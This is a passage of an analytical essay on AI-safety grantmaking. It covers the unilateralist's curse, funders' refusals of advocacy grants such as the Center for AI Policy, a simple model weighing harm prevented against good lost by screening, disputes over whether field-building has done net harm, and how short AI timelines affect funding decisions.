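Another reply is that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. This reply seems weaker, because someone who can choose the voters can get almost any result. Ellsberg also couldn't have asked outsiders about the documents without revealing what was in them.

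The best reply is that other pressures already discouraged people from acting alone. Scholars in past centuries were probably far too deferential to authority. The curse may have partly corrected this, in which case it did good overall, even though it is a real bias. Bostrom and colleagues add that scientists now win prizes for originality, so the pressure to defer may have weakened and the curse may do more harm than it used to.

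The critique on LessWrong that calls the curse "mostly good" starts from the same concession but draws the opposite conclusion. Its author thinks the other pressures are still strong. People copy those around them, stay loyal to friends, and punish dissenters by suing them or withholding money and promotion. Above all, it is hard to find a better way to do anything. On this view, a general principle of conformity further slows progress, and people who want to stop a project should explain the specific harm it would do.

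The critique's historical examples don't all support it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, did good by not passing on the alarm, which is closer to using a veto than to launching a project. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, but their opponents didn't share their aims, so the principle wouldn't have required either of them to stop. Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, is a better example, since the colleagues who doubted him presumably wanted their patients to live.

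One participant in the discussion thought that Ellsberg and his colleagues also had different aims, and that the argument for restraint was stronger within effective altruism, since people join the movement partly because they agree about what is good. Others argued that past experience is a poor guide because technology now lets individuals do irreversible harm. Someone replied that people in any era could have made the same argument.

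The disagreement is about how reluctant people already are to start projects. In the model, five people can each act alone, and the best rule is for each to go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 1.13. A project worth +1 then goes ahead 95 percent of the time. But if the expense and effort of starting anything have already given them a bar that high, and they raise it by another 1.13 after reading about the curse, they correct for the same bias twice and the project goes ahead only 42 percent of the time.

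So the advice suits some people better than others. The effort of checking a grant is about all that discourages a regrantor with $50,000 to spend from making it. The graduate has to give up a salary, write applications and risk looking foolish in front of legislators, and has probably been cautious enough already. Funds with far more good applications than money are in between. Their limited money has already raised their bar, so they would need to be careful about raising it again to account for the curse.

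One commenter suggested a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A vote is useful only if the voters have formed their own opinions, so discouraging disagreement within a field makes its votes less reliable.

### Videos and visits to politicians

The clearest example of caution that now looks mistaken concerns Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. According to the ARM Fund, its team was the first to fund them, while working for the Long-Term Future Fund. At the time, other funders were sceptical of communicating technical ideas to the public except through academic papers and dense blog posts.

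The Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles $39,000 in April 2019. At the time, videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the popular channel Computerphile often passed 100,000, even on subjects such as logical uncertainty. When the fund renewed its support with $60,000 in September 2020, Oliver Habryka thought the work had kept its quality and was still finding an audience.

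The ARM Fund now considers this grant one of its team's better ones, and says the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages about AI risk. The managers made the grant partly to find out whether such videos could work. If any sceptical funder had been able to block the grant, the field might not have found out for years.

This is good evidence that technical videos can attract a large audience without obvious damage, but it comes from the people who made the grant. Nobody has measured how many viewers went on to do useful work or came away with the wrong idea. The other funders may also have doubted that the videos would achieve anything, rather than feared harm, which would have been a different mistake. Similarly, the applicant who raised "yellow flags" for the fund manager turned out well, but a single good outcome can't show that the checks were unnecessary.

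A second example is closer to the graduate's briefings. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* describes an effort to persuade politicians to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The person behind it had no existing political network, but the effort persuaded a third of the people approached. The AI safety people who heard about this were very surprised.

Their surprise suggests that they had been too pessimistic about politicians. Before funding a similar project, though, a funder would want to know how the other two thirds of the politicians reacted. If they were politely uninterested, the effort was a clear success, but if some of them now avoid anyone who mentions AI risk, it also did harm that the success rate doesn't include. People are also more likely to publicise a campaign that went well, so a funder shouldn't expect a beginner in another country to do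 as well.

### Did fear of harm starve political advocacy?

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, accusing AI safety funders of neglecting political advocacy. He was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small organisation that had lobbied the United States Congress for AI safety laws since 2023. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and it closed in 2025 for lack of money. Green-Lowe disclosed that several of the funders he criticised had just turned him down.

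Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. Research papers don't change laws unless somebody turns them into legislation and persuades politicians to support it. He thought funders preferred research because so many of their staff had been researchers.

To test this, he used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to take a census of grantmakers at five AI safety funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), and Macroscopic Ventures. He found one person who was definitely an expert in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with slight political experience as 15 percent of an expert each. This gave the equivalent of five advocacy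 experts, compared with 19 researchers, or nearly four researchers per expert.

Depending on those weights, the ratio ranges from about two to one, if the borderline cases count fully as advocates, to 15 to one, if only the clearest cases count. Green-Lowe also classed some recent graduates as researchers, left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators, and did all the classification himself. But no reasonable choice of weights removes the imbalance, so the census is decent evidence that these funders had few people with political experience.

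The backgrounds of the funders' staff are much weaker evidence about why they refused advocacy grants. Researchers may favour research, but a fund that had already decided to support research for other reasons would also hire researchers. The funders could also consult political experts outside their staff. Green-Lowe acknowledged that most funders sometimes did, though he thought many of these advisers were too junior.

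He published or summarised the answers he had received, and they give a better idea of the funders' motives.

| Funder | Reasons it gave for refusing | Fear of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Doubts about the centre's political skill and lobbying record; scarce money for lobbying groups | Possibly, in a mention of "heightened sensitivities" |
| Longview Philanthropy | More promising projects than its donors could fund | No |
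| Long-Term Future Fund | None at first; later one manager doubted that advocacy was promising, and another disliked the centre's message | Partly |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Stronger applications from other American policy groups | No |
| Macroscopic Ventures | None | Unknown |

The clearest worry about harm, that the centre would spread a distorted idea, came from the Long-Term Future Fund manager who disliked the message. This manager thought the centre was mixing up two claims, that AI systems are unreliable and that they might kill everyone, and feared it would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which the centre had written openly about extinction, and says the manager didn't respond to them.

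Most of the other reasons concern money or ability. Tax law, for example, limits funding for American groups that mainly lobby. These groups usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations. Donors can't deduct gifts to them, and many foundations can't give to them at all. So a funder can think a lobbying group is excellent and still have very little money available for it.

Funders did support some advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had previously backed Green-Lowe's centre. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Open Philanthropy made large grants to another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, including some for its 501(c)(4) work. The guide draws on Tristan Williams's account of the closure of Green-Lowe's centre, where he had worked.

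Williams at first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but changed his mind after talking to people who knew the funders. These people put more of the blame on the centre itself, which had hired too quickly, given some people unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early. He still thought two fears led funders to set too high a standard for advocacy. They worried that a weak group would take up the limited time legislative staff have for AI safety, and that lobbying could backfire by making the subject a partisan issue or establishing a bad law.

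Both are downside risks, so fear of harm probably raised the standard. Williams answered that politicians will fight about AI whether or not safety advocates are involved, so a funder should compare careful advocacy with what would happen without it. He also reported that nobody he consulted had called the centre harmful overall. Some funders may have been too cautious about lobbying in general, but the surviving evidence doesn't show that fear of harm closed this organisation.

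Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft of his criticism a week before publication. Several people corrected factual errors, but he didn't think anyone answered his main complaint. One grantmaker warned him that public criticism would make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

Funders can also turn projects away because they lack staff. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the funder closed one of its open calls so that staff could look for founders. An applicant who missed that call lost a chance of funding without anyone judging the project.

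The centre's last appeal for money shows how refusals can accumulate when nobody knows the reasons for them. One reader gave $10,000 after concluding that the centre might be the best available use of the money. Another warned donors about adverse selection, because the major funders had seen the same strong case and declined. That was sensible advice for someone without political expertise, but some of the funders had also relied on other people's opinions. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the centre, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

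Green-Lowe wrote that if a funder had told him whom the centre had offended, or why its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere. He says no funder did. Donors who trusted the refusals therefore could not tell whether they were avoiding a harmful project or copying another funder's budget decision.

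## Weighing the harm prevented against the good lost

Even a funder who knew that its refusals had stopped some harmful projects would need to know how much good those refusals had prevented. Screening is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the good it prevents and the resources it uses.

Take all the projects that ask a funder for money in a year. Let U be the total good that the useful ones would do and H the total harm that the harmful ones would do, so that funding everything is worth U − H. Suppose screening prevents a share b of the harm, loses a share g of the good, and costs c. The projects that get through are then worth

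(1 − g)U − (1 − b)H − c,

which is more than U − H whenever

bH > gU + c.

If screening is free, it does more good than harm only when b/g, the share of harm prevented divided by the share of good lost, is greater than U/H, the total good divided by the total harm. A funder who refuses projects at random prevents the same share of harm as it loses of good, so b/g is 1, and random refusals help only if the applicants would do more harm than good in total. If they would do three times as much good as harm, the share of harm prevented has to be more than three times the share of good lost.

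### Two sets of a hundred projects

Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) includes anonymised examples of projects that the Long-Term Future Fund refused. (Longtermists try to improve the far future, mostly by preventing catastrophes.) In a discussion of these refusals, Austin Chen, who was building Manifund at the time, imagined two sets of 100 projects for which the harm prevented can be weighed against the good lost. In the first set, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 do almost nothing. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the other 95 do almost nothing.

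In the set with one great project, U is 1,000 and H is 400. Even if screening is free and stops all the harm, it is worthwhile only if it loses less than 40 percent of the good. All the good comes from that one project, so the funder should accept screening only if the chance of refusing the project is below 40 percent.

In the set with two great projects, U is 2,000 and H is 3,000. Funding every project leaves the world 1,000 units worse off, so a funder who can't tell the projects apart should keep the money.

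| Policy | One at +1,000, four at −100 | Two at +1,000, three at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| Fund nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse half at random | +300 | −500 |
| Stop all the harm, lose half the good | +500 | +1,000 |
| Stop 84% of the harm, lose 16% of the good | +776 | +1,200 |

The last row uses the competent reader's error rates from the simple model of the curse. Free screening with those error rates improves both sets, so the choice between them matters most when screening is crude.

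Chen argued that with the first set, a funder who backs everything easily beats one who tries to pick the ten or so best projects. If each harmful project has a 10 percent chance of being picked, selection beats funding everything only when the great project is picked more than 64 percent of the time. That would be hard for anyone reading applications from strangers to achieve. But ten grants cost a tenth as much as a hundred, and few funders could afford all hundred anyway.

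The graduate's legislative briefings fall between Chen's two sets. If a hundred graduates proposed similar briefings in a hundred countries, each with a 15 percent chance of doing $400,000 of good and a 5 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, U would be $6 million and H $5 million. Screening that prevented all the harm could lose up to 83 percent of the good and still break even, before counting its cost or the grant money it saved. For reading groups, H might be a twentieth of U. Screening that lost more than 5 percent of the good groups would then do more harm than good, even if it caught every bad one.

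### What an hour of checking costs

The cost c is mostly grantmakers' time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit in an account. Spread over 2,000 working hours, $30 million is $15,000 an hour, so ten hours of checks on the graduate's $20,000 request would hold up about $150,000 of other grants. The real cost is smaller because that money is delayed rather than lost, but it could easily exceed the value of checking a reading group.

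Chen thought funders should consult each other about grants above roughly $50,000, but that consulting on smaller ones wasn't worth the interruptions and waiting. Manifund had made about 20 grants by then and had checked two of them with other funders. He pointed out that funders who decide in rounds can send each other one list of forty names, while those who decide continuously have to interrupt someone for every applicant.

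The benefit of a check is bH, and the possible harm has little to do with the size of the grant, so the formula gives no reason to base a threshold on grant size, though doing so is convenient. The $20,000 briefings could do $1 million of damage, while a year's salary for a mathematician working alone costs more and endangers hardly anyone, so a funder with time for only one phone call should use it to check the briefings.

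### Can a project fall far below zero?

Chen first compared funding in this field to investing in early-stage start-ups, where an investor will fund 99 failures to avoid missing the next Facebook. Jeff Kaufman objected that such an investor can lose only the money, whereas a grant might fund combative, unconvincing outreach or someone careless with dangerous information.

*How x-risk projects are different from startups* (Kulveit, 2019) had made the same objection at more length. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Most start-ups fail, but their value usually can't go much below zero. Kulveit wrote that investors looking for "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, therefore "do not have to worry about anti-unicorns". A small team trying to influence the long-term future, however, can do harm orders of magnitude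 larger than its budget.

He thought the worst projects might be those that achieve their goals, because a competent team changes the world in subtly wrong ways. In one of his hypothetical examples, a team persuades an international regulator to create an "AI safety certification" before anyone has done the research to support it, and everyone then feels safer than they should. Checking whether a team can deliver what it promises would make this harm more likely, so b could be negative for that sort of check.

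Jonas Vollmer replied that ordinary start-ups also do harm, by injuring customers or drawing people and investment away from better uses. This reply weakens Kulveit's contrast but strengthens Kulveit's case for caution, since it suggests that even venture capitalists ignore some of the harm start-ups do.

Kulveit ends his post by warning readers not to reduce it to "do not start projects" or "do not fund projects". The next day he added that people had already made this mistake at some point, and that the field had lost some value as a result. He described the mood as a pendulum that had swung from enthusiasm for recruiting people and growing everything to a period when few projects started, and he now expected many new ones. He thought people had perhaps worried too much about harm before, and that many now worried too little.

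Attitudes toward caution seem to have kept changing. MacAskill complained of excessive caution in May 2022, and FTX collapsed that November. Remarks by a few prominent people are a poor measure of what funders were doing, but they suggest that a general call for more caution, or for less, can be out of date by the time people act on it.

Chen accepted that there is no limit to how much harm a project can do, but doubted that this should count for much. He felt intuitively that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at the start. His example was Manifold, the forecasting company he had worked on, which looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for an ACX Grant. The start-up incubator Y Combinator had turned it down, but Alexander funded it.

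The example supports Chen's point that funders who pick the most promising applications will miss some excellent ones. It is much weaker evidence against screening for downside risk, because a forecasting website can look likely to fail and still look harmless. Such screening loses a lot of good only if good projects look dangerous. Some do, such as a first approach to a legislature, which could go very well or very badly for much the same reasons. A blanket ban on such approaches would lose all the good along with the harm, so a funder would do better to pay for a pilot or an adviser.

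Past grants can't show which of Chen's sets is closer to the truth, because a few extreme cases could decide it. Suppose that one in twenty sets of a hundred projects also contains a disaster worth −12,000. The average value of funding everything in Chen's more hopeful set would then fall from +600 to zero. A fund that had made 820 grants, like the Long-Term Future Fund, would still have about a 66 percent chance of never having funded such a disaster. Its managers could honestly report a good record while running a programme worth nothing on average. An equally rare and enormous success could just as well be missing from the record, so this is a reason to be uncertain more than pessimistic.

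The formula also treats a unit of harm as cancelling a unit of good, which many people would reject. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, written after FTX collapsed, gives an example of the consequences. Suppose effective altruists can buy a year of healthy life for $100, and the American government values one at $100,000. Counting harm and good equally would then justify costing the public up to $1,000 for every extra dollar raised for effective altruism. The post's author thinks people have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to do good, but also that a crude precautionary rule would prevent almost everything worthwhile.

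A funder can allow for this by multiplying H by a weight. If harm counts double, screening that stops all the harm in Chen's more hopeful set can lose up to 80 percent of the good and still do no worse than funding everything. At a weight of 2.5, funding everything is no better than funding nothing. Two funders with identical forecasts could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same applications because they weight harm differently.

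### Is the work good on balance?

Kulveit and Chen both assumed that the field's ordinary projects do some good or at worst have no effect. Some people inside the field are less sure. In August 2023, Linch and calebp asked for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). One reader would have donated $300,000 to $400,000 immediately if not for a worry that AI safety was in effect a front for making AI more capable.

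Linch, a manager at the fund, replied that he couldn't promise a donation would do more good than harm, because such a claim wouldn't be true. He doubted that anyone working on the long-term future could be more than 60 or 70 percent confident that a particular action was good on balance. Each grant depends on a long chain of assumptions, and he compared it to a coin slightly weighted towards heads. Someone who makes many such bets can still expect to do more good than harm overall, unless one terrible result outweighs the others or all the bets depend on the same mistaken worldview.

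Shared mistakes can greatly reduce the chance that a set of grants does good overall. If 100 independent grants each have a 60 percent chance of being worth +1 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −1, the chance that they do good overall is about 97 percent. If the results have a correlation of 0.1, that chance falls to a little over 70 percent. The average total is +20 in both cases, so a funder who cares only about averages should make the grants either way. But checking each application separately won't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

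Linch stressed that his percentages were rough, and he kept making grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has expressed similar doubts. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him on people who do great safety work but annoy one particular person, which "might be the reason we all go extinct". He said he had heard many such stories. Nobody can check the eventual effects in these cases, and taken literally the worry would apply to anyone who talks to someone important.

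The people who estimate the harm also have reasons to underestimate it. Wei Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good* argues that altruists gain status for trying to do good, long before anyone sees the results. Admitting that a project might do serious harm makes it less impressive, so even sincere people play down the danger. Dai suggested appointing people whose job is to manage risk, but warned of "risk management theaters", where organisations only appear to manage it.

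A community builder who commented on the post had raised such concerns with colleagues and more senior people, who mostly dismissed them. According to this commenter, community builders left when they came to doubt the work, and more optimistic people replaced them. The commenter also said there was plenty of money for anyone who wanted to build the community but none for evaluating whether doing so helped.

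If that is right, the field's confidence comes partly from who has stayed in it. Suppose community building is worth nothing on average, and the people doing it have estimates of its value that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If everyone with a negative estimate leaves, the average estimate among those who remain is +0.8, though nobody has learned anything. The effect is plausible, but the commenter gave no figures on who left or why, and people also leave for better jobs. A funder could learn more by interviewing people who quit than by surveying those who stayed.

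### Habryka's doubts about building the field

The most detailed case that building the field has done harm comes from Oliver Habryka, who spent years on that work. He leads Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong and in August 2021 opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. Some 500 to 600 people used the office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone closed it in March 2023, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) collects the messages in which Habryka and a colleague explained why.

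Habryka thought that talking about the dangers of AI had mostly made people excited about building it. People worried about those dangers had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were responsible for a substantial part of the progress towards human-level AI. He suspected that safety researchers' work on training models from human feedback had made AI commercially useful sooner and attracted a lot of investment. He also found much safety research hard to distinguish from research that simply makes AI more capable. FTX seemed to him unusual in scale but fairly typical in its causes, such as a loose attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results.

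He concluded that much of the work on building the field, including his own, might be making the world worse. But he also suspected his motives, because he felt alienated as the people around him became more professional, and he noted that people in that position often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the old days. His colleague interviewed 16 people who used the office and became more hopeful after learning of benefits he hadn't known about.

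Screening out clumsy beginners, the applicants funders usually worry about, would have prevented almost none of the harm on Habryka's list. The people involved were able and well connected, and many funders would have been delighted to support them.

Some readers didn't see why the founding of OpenAI years earlier was a reason to close an office in 2023, or why Lightcone couldn't just choose its guests more carefully. Lightcone later did something similar with its newer venue, Lighthaven, which mostly charges for its services and hosts events. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas about 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old office. Habryka still held the broader view in June 2024, when he wrote in a discussion under *JWS's Quick takes* that most effective altruist community building was "net-negative for the world".

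Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, takes the opposite view. She helps run Coefficient Giving's grants for this work, which came to more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 her team surveyed people doing or likely to do useful work on catastrophic risks. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a quarter named university groups. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey by the same funder as evidence that the field would have grown much less without such projects.

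The survey is good evidence that these programmes change careers, but it can't show what the respondents would otherwise have done. It also leaves out people whom a programme put off, and it doesn't measure whether the respondents' work helps. Habryka's complaint is about what the recruits went on to do, so he could accept every figure in the survey.

When a commenter raised the founding of the three companies, Bergal replied that anyone who blames the field for them should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes. Without that movement, she thought, the world would have faced the same dangers slightly later and less prepared. She added that AI now attracts so much money from elsewhere that a new training programme can hardly speed it up. This second argument seems strong for grants made today, even if it doesn't settle what happened in 2015. She said her reasons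 were close to ones Habryka had given, so the two may disagree less about the past than their conclusions suggest.

Someone from MATS, which trains safety researchers, reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job making AI more capable. By this rough measure, the programme does net harm only if the average capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. The same person guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten, though people who run a programme may overrate its graduates. Habryka's doubt about safety research matters more than the exact guess, because if three of those eight safety jobs mostly make AI more capable, the ratio falls to five to four.

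Another comment in the discussion of Bergal's essay proposed a test for telling good field-building from bad. By this test, field-building is harmful if it mostly sends people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and useful if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The test would take little effort to apply, and if it works, it would stop far more harm than good. The commenter didn't publish a list of which organisations pass and which fail, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

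### When there may be little time left

These calculations all depend on how soon AI transforms the world. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If that happens by the end of 2027, outreach to students is worth much less, because few will have time to do useful work. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, according to the note. Something growing at that rate would be up to 1.25 times its current size after one year and 2.4 to 7.5 times its current size after nine.

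Delay therefore wastes a larger share of a project's value when time is short. Suppose that screening takes three months and that a project's benefits build up evenly until the deadline. With one year left, every project that passes loses a quarter of its value. In Chen's more hopeful set, screening that stops all the harm is then worthwhile only if it blocks no more than 20 percent of the good, instead of 40. With nine years left, the limit is 38 percent. A five-day check wastes little value even with one year left, so short timelines favor quick phone calls over slow committees.

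The effect on reputational harm is less obvious, because it depends on when the field needs its reputation. Goodwill among legislative staff might be useful gradually. Suppose the $400,000 benefit and the $1 million harm of the graduate's briefings would both be spread evenly over ten years, but only two of those years remain. The expected harm falls from $50,000 to $10,000, and the expected benefit falls from $60,000 to $12,000. The grant still costs $20,000, so its value drops from −$10,000 to −$18,000. The shorter period doesn't make the project worth funding, because it reduces the benefit along with the harm.

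Goodwill might instead matter mostly at one moment, such as a vote on an emergency AI law. If a fifth of the staff leave every year, 64 percent of those who sat through a bad briefing will still be there after two years, but only 11 percent after ten. Better speakers could brief all the newcomers over ten years, but the damage would be hard to repair before a vote only two years away. Short timelines would then be a reason for more care with this audience, even if they were a reason for less almost everywhere else.

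Timelines also affect whose goodwill is worth protecting. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025), which discusses strategy after the Republicans' return to power in Washington, argues that Democrats could still matter a lot unless timelines are extremely short, so people worried about AI should avoid alienating the left. A campaigner who expects everything to be decided within a year has much less reason to care what the opposition thinks. If the campaigner is wrong about the date, any goodwill lost will hurt the rest of the field too.

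People who build the field disagree about how much to change. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that about half of those who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already put less effort into reaching complete beginners. Someone replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so only outreach to much younger people, such as high school students, loses much of its value. Others pointed out that the argument applies less to policy and communications, where the graduate works.

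Expert forecasts have also moved a lot. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, then a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts began predicting that AI would very soon improve itself at a rapidly increasing rate. A funder who thinks one year and nine years are equally likely, and equally important, should accept losing at most 30 percent of the good in Chen's more hopeful set to a three-month screening process.
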